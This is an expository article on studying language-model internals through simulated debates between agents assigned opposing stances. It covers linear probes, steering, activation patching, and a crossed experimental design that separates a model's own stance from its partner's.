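# Simulated dialogues between opposed language-model agents as a way to study model internals

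## What the setup is and how a model's internal states are read

Simulated dialogue between opposed language-model agents is a method in interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally. A researcher assigns opposing positions on a question to two language models, or to two copies of one model, has them argue for several turns, and records the internal numbers that one of them produces as it reads and writes. The researcher wants to learn whether a model arguing one side also represents the other, and whether it keeps the two distinct. The method combines two lines of research. One simulates conversations between models and studies the transcripts, and the other examines the internals of a single model, mostly while it processes short texts.

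For example, in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), agents debated for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics, including tuition-free college. Both agents were instructed to contribute reasoned opinions to an online forum. The supporter's instructions added that free tuition could reduce student debt and benefit society, while the opposer's added that it is not truly free and costs taxpayers billions. A neutral opening message mentioned both considerations and asked for thoughts. The supporter might then argue that graduates without debt can start businesses sooner, and the opposer might reply that taxpayers now carry that debt. If the supporter pointed out that taxpayers already fund schools on the same reasoning, the opposer could answer that nearly everyone finishes school, while many who enter college leave without a degree.

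Ko and Geiping studied only the text of such debates, and several of the models they used are commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. To study internals, a researcher would run the supporter on a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available, and save what the model computes as it reads each of the opposer's messages and writes its own.

### Agents, stances and turns

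In this research, an agent is a model run on a prompt that contains a role, a stance and the conversation so far. On each agent's turn, a program assembles that prompt, the model writes a reply, and the program adds the reply to both agents' histories. A stance is the position on a stated question that a researcher assigns to an agent or that the agent expresses. "Own stance" means the stance of the agent whose internal states the researcher reads, and "partner stance" means the other agent's. Two agents assigned contrary stances on the same question form an opposed pair.

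The two agents can run on the same model. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), both debaters in a run come from one prompt template and one model. Ko and Geiping call a dialogue between two copies of a model self-play, and a dialogue between different models mixed-play. Either way, the agents exchange only text, not internal states. In the tuition debate, neither agent is given the other's instructions, so any information the supporter's model has about the opposer's stance must come from the conversation. The supporter's model computes its own vectors for the opposer's words in the context of the supporter's instructions, so these vectors differ from the ones computed when the opposer wrote those words, even if both agents run on identical weights.

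Chat models expect a conversation in a fixed layout, with markers that open and close each turn and label it as the user's or the assistant's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the ordinary arrangement, in which the person's query goes into the user slot and the model continues the text in the assistant slot. A dialogue between agents has no human user, so the program usually puts an agent's own earlier lines in the assistant slot and its partner's lines in the user slot. A sentence the opposer writes about taxpayers therefore carries the assistant label in the opposer's context and the user label in the supporter's. The prompt in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of group debate on logic puzzles, tells each agent that the history marks its own responses as its own. This labelling makes measurements harder to interpret, because one that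 seems to pick out "my side" may only be picking out "text in the assistant slot".

### What the model computes as it reads

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, a layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector and do not overwrite it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

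h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where Attn also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and the program picks one.

The running vector h for a token is called the residual stream. Later papers credit this way of describing transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a debate of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 vectors, or about 131 million numbers, from the residual stream alone.

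Researchers have to choose which token to read. Attention runs only backwards, so the vector for a word in the opposer's second message cannot reflect anything in the third. Only the last token has access to the whole conversation, which makes it a natural place to read. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) traces how models change their answers in group discussion, and measures internal states at the point where the next token must be the letter of the chosen answer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) append a yes/no question to a stretch of dialogue and read the residual stream at the token "Yes" or "No". They supply both answers in turn, which lets them compare how the model represents an answer it would give with one it would not. A model computes activations for any text it processes, including text it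 did not write, so researchers can also feed it a replayed script, a conversation that a person or, often, another model wrote in advance, as if it had taken place.

### Probes, steering and patching

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out that each component adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can read, add to or replace the vector at one layer and leave the rest of the computation as it was. Each of these operations is the basis of a technique.

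Reading is the job of a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as a stance, from activations. They collect vectors from many dialogues in which they know the label, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

comes close to 1 when, say, the partner supports the policy and close to 0 when the partner opposes it. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe that succeeds on dialogues outside its training set shows that the activations contain information about the label in an easily readable form. It does not show that the model makes any use of the information. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, recalls a further pitfall: a probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. In the tuition debate, a probe might learn that traces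 of the word "taxpayers" go with opposition, even if the model had formed nothing that corresponds to "my partner opposes this".

Steering means adding a chosen vector v to a model's activations h, giving h + αv, to see whether the model's output changes. The number α sets the strength. A common way to find v, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference. This assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving along v strengthens the concept. The addition also carries forward to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. If the output shifts in the predicted way, steering shows that the direction can influence the model's output.

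In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotion words from stories that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities and computed a rating for each activity from those choices. Adding the "blissful" vector on the words that named an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

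Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. A researcher might prepare two tuition debates that differ only in the partner's stance, and copy the residual stream at one layer and one token from the first debate into the second. If the next reply changes to fit the first debate, the information at that layer and token affected the output. An advantage over steering is that the model computed the inserted vector itself, whereas a strong steering vector can push the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

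### The research question

With these tools, researchers can put a question about the supporter's model in three parts:

1. Does the model hold information about the other agent's view?
2. Does it keep that information apart from the view it is voicing?
3. Does the information affect what the model says?

Asking the agent directly would be simpler, but its answer would be part of the debate, and such answers can be poor evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared what models stated about the hidden parts of a game with what probes recovered from their activations, and found that the probes were substantially more accurate.

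Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied an early form of the question using stories instead of debates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor either watches or does not. The researchers labeled statements such as "the pitcher contains oat milk" by whether Noor would believe them and, separately, by whether an all-knowing observer would. They then trained separate probes on the attention components of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Probes on many components could predict the observer's view. Most did no better than chance on Noor's view, but probes on a group of components in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Steering along a direction for "true for Noor, false for the observer" raised the model's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on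 characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Steering with a random vector left accuracy on false beliefs at 33%. This is good evidence that a model can represent another's view and that the representation can affect its answers. However, the stories described Noor in the third person, and the model was not given a side to argue.

The closest result on whether a model keeps two speakers' views apart concerns emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently, and found that the directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a shift along one hardly changes the reading along the other. Very similar directions appeared when the speakers were called only "Person 1" and "Person 2", which suggests that the directions are not specific to the user or the assistant. If stances work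 the same way, the supporter's model would have one direction for the current speaker's stance and another for the listener's, and the agent that each direction tracks would switch at every turn. Opposed pairs alone cannot show this, because each agent's stance determines its partner's, so researchers add agreeing pairs in a crossed design.

The three answers can also differ. A model can easily hold information about its partner, since the opposer's arguments are in its context and a probe may need little more than their vocabulary to detect it. Using that information is harder. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that models represent what the sender of a message intended more reliably than they act on it.

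Most research on debate between models has a different purpose. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared methods in which debate is supposed to produce better answers to medical and reasoning questions. In some, several agents show one another their answers and revise them. In one called Multi-Persona, an affirmative "angel" and a negative "devil" present their answers to a judge agent, which decides on the final solution. Debate did not reliably beat other methods, such as sampling many answers from one model and taking the most frequent. Multi-Persona's final answers were on average worse than the first agent's opening answer, which Smit and colleagues attribute to the devil's role of disagreeing even when the angel is right. That persistent disagreement is useful for reading activations, because the dialogue needs no correct answer or judge, only two speakers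 who hold known and different stances for long enough to measure.

### Playing a part

A model that argues for free tuition because a prompt told it to may not "believe" in free tuition in any sense. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats this kind of behavior as role-play. A language model learns from a vast body of human text to predict how a passage continues. If the passage describes a character and begins a dialogue, the most plausible continuation is what that character would say next. On this account, the model's argument for free tuition is a line spoken in character, and it is a mistake to read it as a report of the model's beliefs.

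The dialogue is more like improvised theatre than a scripted play, because the model does not settle on a character beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A model that has supposedly thought of an object will name one at the end that fits all its answers, but if the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Each answer narrowed the range of candidates, but the model had not chosen one in advance. By the same reasoning, the supporter could at first be a student, an economist or a politician, and each message rules out some of these possibilities.

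Marks and colleagues extend the idea to present-day assistants. They compare the model to an author and treat the helpful Assistant as a character that developers refine after the initial training. They think it is sensible to speak of a character's beliefs but risky to speak of the model's, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. Shanahan and colleagues are stricter, and hold that it makes little sense to say a dialogue agent literally has beliefs.

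The word "stance" leaves open whether a model believes the position it argues or is only playing a part. A successful probe doesn't settle this, because a direction that tracks the model's own stance may be tracking the part rather than anything the model treats as true. Studies disagree about how much playing a part changes a model's internal representations. Lampinen and colleagues saw internal readings of factuality flip as a model took each side of an argument. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its statements but barely moved its internal representation of truth.

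## Why use two speakers who disagree, and what else must vary

When a researcher assigns two agents opposite sides of a debate, the researcher knows both stances before the debate starts, rather than having to infer them as in ordinary conversation. The researcher can then label every token with the stance of the agent that wrote it and the stance of its opponent. However, these labels record the assigned stance, which a model may not adopt. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, gave agents starting opinions on twelve topics and found that some did not hold their assigned opinion even before the discussion began.

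If the two agents disagree, researchers can tell whose view a measurement reflects. Suppose both agents support free tuition, and a probe trained on other texts detects "support" in one agent's activations. The reading could reflect that agent's stance or its partner's. If the partner opposes free tuition, the two explanations predict different readings. A reading that stays at "support" throughout the debate reflects the agent's own stance, while one that changes at every turn reflects the stance of whoever is speaking.

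The researcher can also swap the sides while keeping the question and, with a replayed script, even the words the same. The model reads the same tuition debate twice, once instructed to be the supporter and once the opponent, so any difference in its activations comes from which side it has. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) swapped the priorities of two linked copies of a model that were choosing a delivery service. The priority that had won before still tended to win after the swap, which showed that the receiving copy was responding to what the priority was rather than whose it was.

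A debate between two agents gives the model only one other speaker to represent, and it is the one that models seem to represent best. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, one after another, each with a trait such as patience or ambition. They trained a probe to recover every character's trait at each later point in the text. The probe was almost perfect for the character being described and strong for the previous one, but much weaker for earlier characters, except the first. If stances behave like these traits, the partner's stance should be easier to recover in a two-agent debate, because the partner is always the most recent other speaker. In a debate among six agents, a probe might miss one agent's stance only because that agent last spoke several turns ago.

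### A single prompt, a story or a group

A single prompt takes less compute than a debate and is easier to control. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used requests that leaned toward one side of a question, and trained probes on whether the lean matched the side the model picked when it had to choose. On public policy questions, the open-weight model Ministral's answers followed the user's lean almost perfectly, but a probe still recovered Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Because there was no second speaker, neither position could shift during the test. However, the model's own side came from its training, so the researchers could not reverse it as they could an assigned stance. The user also only leaned toward a side in one request and did not defend it over several turns.

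A story gives better control than a debate over what another mind knows. In the false-belief stories of Zhu and colleagues, a character's belief follows from what she saw, so she need not state it, and the labels cover all four combinations of her belief and the observer's. In a debate, the partner states its view openly. But a story gives the model no side to argue, so there is no risk that the model will confuse its own side with another's.

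Studying majorities or the spread of opinions requires a group. A group also makes it possible to separate "my partner's stance" from "the stance of anyone but me", which are the same when there are two speakers. But the number of possible arrangements grows quickly as agents are added. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used three agents, a neutral one, a Republican and a Democrat, and could test all six speaking orders. If each agent can take one of two stances, two agents allow eight kinds of dialogue (two orders times four combinations of stances), while five allow 3,840 (120 orders times 32 combinations).

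### When one stance gives away the other

The method's main flaw is that if every pair is opposed, the partner's stance is always the opposite of the model's own. A probe trained to predict the partner's stance can then always be right by detecting the model's own stance and inverting it, even if the model represents nothing about its partner.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 dialogues and a probe that predicts the partner's stance by reading the speaker's own stance and inverting it. If all the pairs are opposed, the probe scores 100%. If 800 are opposed, it is wrong on the 200 agreeing pairs and scores 80%. In a balanced crossed design, with 500 of each, it scores 50%, which is chance. Making agreeing pairs the majority would bring the problem back. With only 200 opposed pairs, a probe that reads the speaker's own stance and does not invert it would score 80%.

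Psychologists who study couples and friends have the same problem. Kenny (2015), in *Dyadic Analysis*, calls a variable "within-dyads" if the two members' scores add up to the same total in every pair, and "mixed" if it varies both within and between pairs. In a study of friendships, women might be more intimate than men, or people of either gender might be more intimate with women. If every friendship in the sample joins a man and a woman, gender is a within-dyads variable. The study then cannot separate the effect of a person's own gender from the effect of their friend's gender unless it also includes same-gender friendships. Stance is likewise a within-dyads variable when every pair of speakers disagrees, and adding pairs who agree makes it mixed.

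A little algebra shows exactly what is lost. Let s be own stance and p partner stance, each equal to +1 for support and −1 for opposition. Suppose that the activations at some token are

h = c + s·u + p·v + s·p·m + noise,

where c is a constant vector, u is the direction for own stance, v is the direction for partner stance, and m is a direction for whether the two agree. In opposed pairs p = −s, so

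h = (c − m) + s·(u − v) + noise.

Opposed dialogues determine only the difference u − v, however many the researcher collects. A model that does not represent its partner's stance (v = 0) can therefore produce the same data as one that does. In agreeing pairs p = s, so the activations are (c + m) + s·(u + v) plus noise. With both kinds of pair, the researcher can get u by halving the sum of the two stance effects, and v by subtracting the opposed effect from the agreeing one and halving the result.

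Statisticians call this confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives a simple chemistry example in which every run at 250 degrees uses 1.0% catalyst and every run at 200 degrees uses 1.5%. No analysis of those runs can show whether temperature or catalyst changed the yield.

A probe trained to detect partner stance may also rely on own stance, even when the model represents partner stance clearly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use correlated features even when the target concept's features are enough for 100% accuracy. The proof covers probes that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If some correlated features also separate those examples, giving them some weight moves the boundary further away, so the trained probe uses them. A dataset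 of mostly opposed pairs could therefore yield a "partner stance" direction that is partly an own-stance direction, and steering along it would shift both.

Experiments on an image-recognition network suggest that the effect can be large. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a probe to detect a concept such as "horse", collected pictures that it wrongly classified as horses, and trained a new probe using those pictures in place of real pictures of horses. Across 148 concepts, the new probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

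Some common checks do not catch a partner-stance probe that merely inverts own stance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a control in which researchers shuffle the training labels and confirm that accuracy falls. This rules out a score that comes only from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure. But shuffling the partner-stance labels also breaks their link with own stance, so an inverting probe would still pass. The same study leaves entire types of scenario out of training, which guards against shortcuts tied to particular settings. Leaving out debate topics would not help, since partner stance is the opposite of own stance in every topic.

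### A design with sixteen cells

The remedy is to vary each speaker's stance independently, along with two other features of the conversation that could be mistaken for a stance or for a sense of whose stance it is. Each of these four factors has two settings, so there are 16 kinds of dialogue, or cells.

| Factor | Settings | Confound removed by varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Own stance | Support or oppose | The opinion the model has from its training |
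| Partner stance | Support or oppose | The negation of own stance |
| Who speaks first | Studied agent or partner | Position in the conversation |
| Chat slot of the studied agent's lines | Assistant or user | The label that the chat format puts on the text |

A dataset of 1,600 dialogues would have 100 for each of the 16 combinations of settings. Each factor would then have the same mix of the other three at both of its settings, so no factor would be correlated with another.

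The studied agent's own stance has to vary because models come to a debate with opinions. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) describes an experiment on climate change in which one agent received no stance. Before the debate, that agent rated the claim that human activity is the main cause on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 5.91 when it ran on GPT-6 Luna and 4.72 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For most of the six models that Brockers and colleagues tested, the pull toward the model's default opinion influenced changes of opinion more than the other agent's arguments did. If the studied agent always argued for human causation, a researcher could not distinguish its assigned side from the opinion it already had.

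Speaking order matters too. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* found that all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. The difference appeared mainly in the opening statements and first rounds, and had largely disappeared by the closing remarks. *When Order Matters* (2026), a study of group debate between stronger and weaker models, found that the strong agent influenced the final answer less when it spoke last than when it spoke first. Both results concern what agents write, but order could also affect activations. The first character in Bogdan and Lindsey's descriptions stayed readable far into the text. If the partner always opened the debate, its stance might be easy to read because it came first, not because it belonged to the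 partner.

The strongest evidence for varying the chat slot comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They placed the same text in an assistant message, a user message or a system message (the slot for general instructions). In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. In one, Qwen3.8-27B, they were distinct at all 64 layers. Since the words were identical, only the label could have caused the difference, and a probe for "my side" could detect it.

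Other studies found representations that do not depend on the slot. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, Bogdan and Lindsey found separate directions for the current character and the previous one, and these directions were the same whichever party was speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same for the emotions of two speakers. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a model could mark which slot a text came from and still represent its contents in terms of the current and the previous speaker. We can't know in advance whether a stance probe will pick up the slot or the distinction between current and previous speaker, so it is safer to vary the slot.

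Developers train chat models to write in the assistant slot, so a model writing in the user slot would be in an unfamiliar position. To vary the slot without this problem, the researcher takes a finished debate, swaps the user and assistant labels, and records activations as the model reads it. The instructions still state which side is the model's own. Some chat formats also require a user message at the start. Without a neutral opening message, the agent in the user slot would always speak first, and speaking order would be confounded with slot.

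Slot and speaking order can also interact. Li and colleagues asked models to identify who wrote a message, both when the message opened the conversation and when it answered a user's request. Gemma-4-31B recognized its own messages when they answered a request, but it was not one of the seven models that recognized their own messages when these opened the conversation. Testing each slot in only one speaking order could miss such a difference.

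A researcher who can't run all sixteen cells can run eight, with equal numbers of agreeing and opposed pairs, and set the chat slot by multiplying the codes (+1 or −1) of the other three factors. All four factors then vary independently of one another, whereas using only opposed pairs would make two of them inseparable. However, by the rules in NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, this half makes whether the agents agree inseparable from the combination of speaking order and slot. If that turns out to matter, the researcher can later run the other eight cells, which NIST calls the "other half" of the design.

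Agreement matters here because models seem to represent it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, a probe for whether a request matched the model's side worked across different kinds of request, including advocating a position, discussing a hypothetical case and advising a person. Agreement also changes the text of a debate, since two supporters of free tuition have little to rebut and may spend their turns endorsing each other. Kenny treats similarity between partners as a separate effect and recommends estimating it only after controlling for the effects of each person. The term m in the equation above represents this similarity effect.

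Even in the balanced design, a linear probe could predict partner stance with 75% accuracy using only own stance and agreement. For instance, it could predict "support" when the studied agent supports the policy and the two agree, and "oppose" in every other case. It would be wrong only when the studied agent opposes the policy and the partner supports it. Ordinary training on exactly balanced data should not produce this kind of rule, because neither own stance nor agreement predicts partner stance on its own, but training on uneven data might. Reporting accuracy separately for the four combinations of stances would reveal such a rule.

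The design could also vary the wording of each statement. Some models tend to agree with any statement they are given, so Brockers and colleagues worded each one both positively and negatively. Siahkamari and colleagues also used two opposite wordings, and crossed them with the model in each role, the stance of one agent and an instruction to persuade, which gave 48 cells with ten debates in each. Adding wording to the design above would double it from 16 cells to 32.

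### Neutral partners and bystanders

Using a partner with no stance is another way to separate the two views. A neutral partner has p = 0 in the equation, which leaves h = c + s·u plus noise, so the effect of the studied agent's own stance can be seen alone. Neutral partners can also be used to test a probe already trained on partner stance. The probe's output should stay near the middle whichever side the studied agent takes. If the output moves with that agent's side, the probe is at least partly detecting the agent's own stance.

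An agent told to be neutral may still favor one side. In the climate debates of Siahkamari and colleagues, agents assigned a neutral position averaged 3.86 at the start and 4.58 at the end, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 is the midpoint. A researcher who assumes that such an agent has no stance will miss its mild support. It is better to measure the neutral agent's position during the debate and to choose questions on which the model has little inclination either way.

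A bystander is a third party whose view appears in the conversation but who does not take part. A bystander is most useful when it holds a position that neither speaker holds. In the tuition debate, one agent might want free tuition for everyone, the other might want it for nobody, and the bystander, a colleague of theirs, might want it only for students from poor families. The researcher rotates the three positions among the three parties. The two speakers still never agree, but an agent's own stance leaves two possibilities for its partner's, so a probe that reads only the agent's own stance can identify the partner's at most half the time. Random guessing among the three positions would be right a third of the time.

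The bystander also helps show what a "partner" direction represents. If the direction fits the bystander's view as well as the partner's, it probably represents other people's views in general. Xu's experiment included a bystander called Robin, whose priority neither copy shared. The position of the bystander's view in the text should vary too, because Bogdan and Lindsey's results suggest that a recently mentioned party is easier to read from the model's internals than an earlier one.

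### When opposed pairs are enough

These extra conditions may be unnecessary if the question is only how a model's internal state follows the role it is playing. Lampinen and colleagues studied a question of this kind with a script in which two copies of a language model argued over whether they are conscious, and they saw factuality readings flip with the role. They did not claim that the model represents its partner separately, so they did not need to rule out a probe that merely inverts the model's own stance. Agreeing pairs would have added little, since both speakers would have argued the same side.

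The reply is right about that question, but the conclusion it supports is narrow. In an opposed pair, each speaker always faces someone on the other side, so a reading that flips could reflect the stance the model is voicing, the stance it is answering, or both. Only an agreeing or neutral partner can separate these. Order and chat slot must also vary. The role changes at every turn of an argument. If each speaker keeps one slot, the label on the text changes at every turn too, so a flip from turn to turn might be due entirely to the label.

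## Writing the conversations and keeping each side to its position

A crossed design assigns each agent a stance but cannot make the agent keep arguing it. That depends on how the researcher writes the conversations: the topics, the wording of the stance in the instructions, who writes the turns, how long the debate runs, and how the researcher measures each agent's stance along the way. Tighter control usually makes a dialogue less like one that models would have by themselves. With too little control, an agent may drift to its partner's side, which makes the labels on its later turns wrong.

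### Choosing topics

A topic needs two sides that the model can argue. Ko and Geiping used topics ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon GO and took arguments for and against each from the website ProCon.org, so both agents started with comparable material.

Models seldom favor both sides of a question equally. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had GPT-6-sol play 640 Korean citizens and choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. On seven of the questions, more than 65% of the simulated citizens chose the same position. On one question, about balancing work and family, so few chose the minority position that the researchers could not set up a balanced debate using only agents who had picked their own sides.

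On questions with a scientific consensus, a model may refuse to argue against the consensus. Brockers and colleagues assigned agents running on Llama-3.1-8B to strongly disagree that vaccinations are necessary for public health, and measured their opinions on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One agent scored −1.98, as intended, but another with the same assignment scored +1.99. The second agent's prompt contained a disclaimer about not promoting anti-vaccination views.

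Debates about matters of taste can fail differently. The same researchers could not get agents running on DolphinMixtral, a model fine-tuned to give more diverse opinions, to hold extreme views on whether Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky. Contested policy questions such as free tuition are probably safer than either kind, but a researcher still has to measure the model's leaning on each one.

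### Wording the stance instruction

The simplest instruction states the agent's position. Ko and Geiping included arguments in each agent's instructions and told the agent that it "intrinsically" believed them. Supplying arguments lets the researcher control what information the agent has, but the agent may repeat them, and a probe may then learn their vocabulary. Ko and Geiping's prompt also told agents not to finish the other participant's thought. Without such a rule, an agent might write its partner's lines, and the researcher would label those words with the wrong stance.

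Brockers and colleagues used a less direct method. One copy of the model wrote a short monologue in the voice of a person with the assigned opinion, and a fresh copy received that monologue as its own thoughts. Since each monologue is different, a probe cannot rely on one fixed sentence. But the monologue can fail to express the assigned opinion, which is how the vaccination agent came to support vaccines.

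More forceful instructions do not necessarily make an agent firmer. In half of their debates on climate change, Siahkamari and colleagues told the agent with the assigned stance to manipulate and persuade its partner. These agents accepted their partner's arguments in 86% of turns, compared with 88% for agents without the extra instruction.

A researcher can also train the stance into the model. Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement that climate change is an important issue. When they assigned strong disagreement, the opinions of the version trained on it moved toward disagreement, while those of the untrained models in the comparison moved toward agreement. Training the stance in has a serious drawback for a study of internals. The two agents no longer run on the same weights, so a difference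 between their activations could come from the training instead of the stance.

### Who writes the turns

A conversation is called on-policy if the studied model generated its turns. A replayed script is the other extreme, in which the model writes nothing. In between, a researcher can let the model write its own turns and fix only the partner's lines, which makes the partner a scripted peer.

| Source of the turns | What the researcher gains | What the researcher loses |
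|---|---|---|
| Replayed script | Control of every word; the same text can be read under different instructions | The studied model did not write its own lines and might never have done so |
| Scripted peer | Control of the partner's stance and wording | The partner cannot answer what the agent says |
| Self-play | Both sides write in the same model's style | Control of the wording; both agents share the same leanings |
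| Mixed-play | Partners with different habits and leanings | Control of the wording; style can reveal who is speaking |

Neither side can drift from its position when the researcher replays a fixed script. But the model's activations on the script may differ from those in an on-policy conversation, and the researcher has to test for this separately.

How the program labels a line also affects whether an agent changes its position. Jang and colleagues gave agents a single argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. When the label presented the argument as the agent's own last turn, 93% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. The share was 74% with no label, 34% when the label named an expert, and 18% when it named another participant. In all six models tested, agents switched less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no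 source. A line that a researcher writes for the studied agent is therefore much more likely to change that agent's position than the same line written for its partner.

In mixed-play, models also pick up their partner's habits. Ko and Geiping found that models commented more on the conversation when debating Claude Haiku than when debating a copy of themselves. In one debate about banning cell phones, Claude Haiku asked whether the two agents had really tested their consensus, and Gemini Flash Lite soon began to reflect on the discussion in the same way. If Claude Haiku always played the opposer, a probe for "my partner opposes this" could succeed by detecting such commentary. The researcher can prevent this by having each model argue each side equally often.

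The choice of models also affects whether the agents' positions stay apart. Siahkamari and colleagues measured the gap between two agents' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The gap narrowed by 1.26 points on average when both agents ran on GPT-6 Luna. When both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it narrowed by 0.25 points, too little to rule out chance. When each agent ran on a different model, the gap widened by 0.83 or 0.70 points, depending on which model had the assigned stance. Pairing different models may preserve opposition better, but the evidence covers only one topic and two models, and a wider gap does not mean that each agent kept to its own side.

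### How long to let them argue

A longer debate gives more tokens to measure but may not contain more opposition. Ko and Geiping had a judge model rate how far each message agreed with the one before it, from −1 to 1. The average rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while the share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. In a debate on school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended by complimenting each other's thoughtfulness. As the debates went on, the agents also used a narrower vocabulary and moved further from the original topic.

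In the five-round dialogues of Brockers and colleagues, opinions usually settled after one or two rounds, so many short debates are likely to be more useful than a few long ones, unless the researcher wants to study how opinions drift. However, with only two or three turns per agent, it is hard to separate a representation of the partner's stance from the effects of the opening message.

### Measuring stance after each turn

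Researchers usually check an agent's stance by asking the agent. Ko and Geiping had each agent rate six statements from 1 to 5 after every turn, with the whole conversation in its context. For free tuition, the statements were two arguments for it, two arguments against it, a direct declaration of support and a direct declaration of opposition. Ko and Geiping got very similar results when they asked how correct each statement was instead of what the agent's stance was.

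The question should not stay in the agent's history, because declaring a position could change how the agent argues. Brockers and colleagues deleted each question and answer before the debate continued. When the model had to answer with a number from 1 to 5, they also recorded the probability of each option and used these probabilities to calculate a weighted average. The probabilities show whether a middling score reflects a firm "neither agree nor disagree" or a spread across several answers. When an agent's answer was more spread out, its next change of opinion tended to vary more. This correlation was weak for Llama (0.38) and strong for Qwen (0.95).

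An agent's reported rating may not match its behavior in the debate. Siahkamari and colleagues had agents accept, reject or ignore each argument. They kept a running score that moved one point toward the partner for each acceptance and one point away for each rejection. This score matched the agent's reported rating only about a third of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring rule, since an agent can grant a point about cost without changing its mind about tuition. Even so, researchers who label turns from the text alone could get different labels than researchers who ask the agent.

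A general impression of the transcript cannot replace either measurement. Jang and colleagues compared debates in which 47% of the agents changed sides with debates in which none did. Judge models rated the debates without changes higher on respect and at least as high on justification and responding to others. Agents that never changed sides were also more likely to give reasons for both sides. Researchers who label every token with an agent's stance should therefore expect some of its sentences to sound like its partner's.

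### Drift in 20-turn debates

In Ko and Geiping's debates, published in June 2026, models differed in how closely they kept to an assigned side. In debates between different models, those from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families tended to move toward neutral, whether they started as supporter or opposer. In some cases a GPT opposer became more supportive as the debate went on. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

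Ko and Geiping also ran debates between two copies of a model in which both were "discussants" with no assigned side. Grok 4.1 remained on the supportive side of the midpoint of 3, and Claude Haiku stayed below it. Grok's firmness as a supporter may therefore come partly from its own leaning. The comparison is imperfect because these debates paired a model with itself, while the stance results above come from mixed pairs. The levels are also averages across topics, so a model near the midpoint could still lean heavily in opposite directions on different topics.

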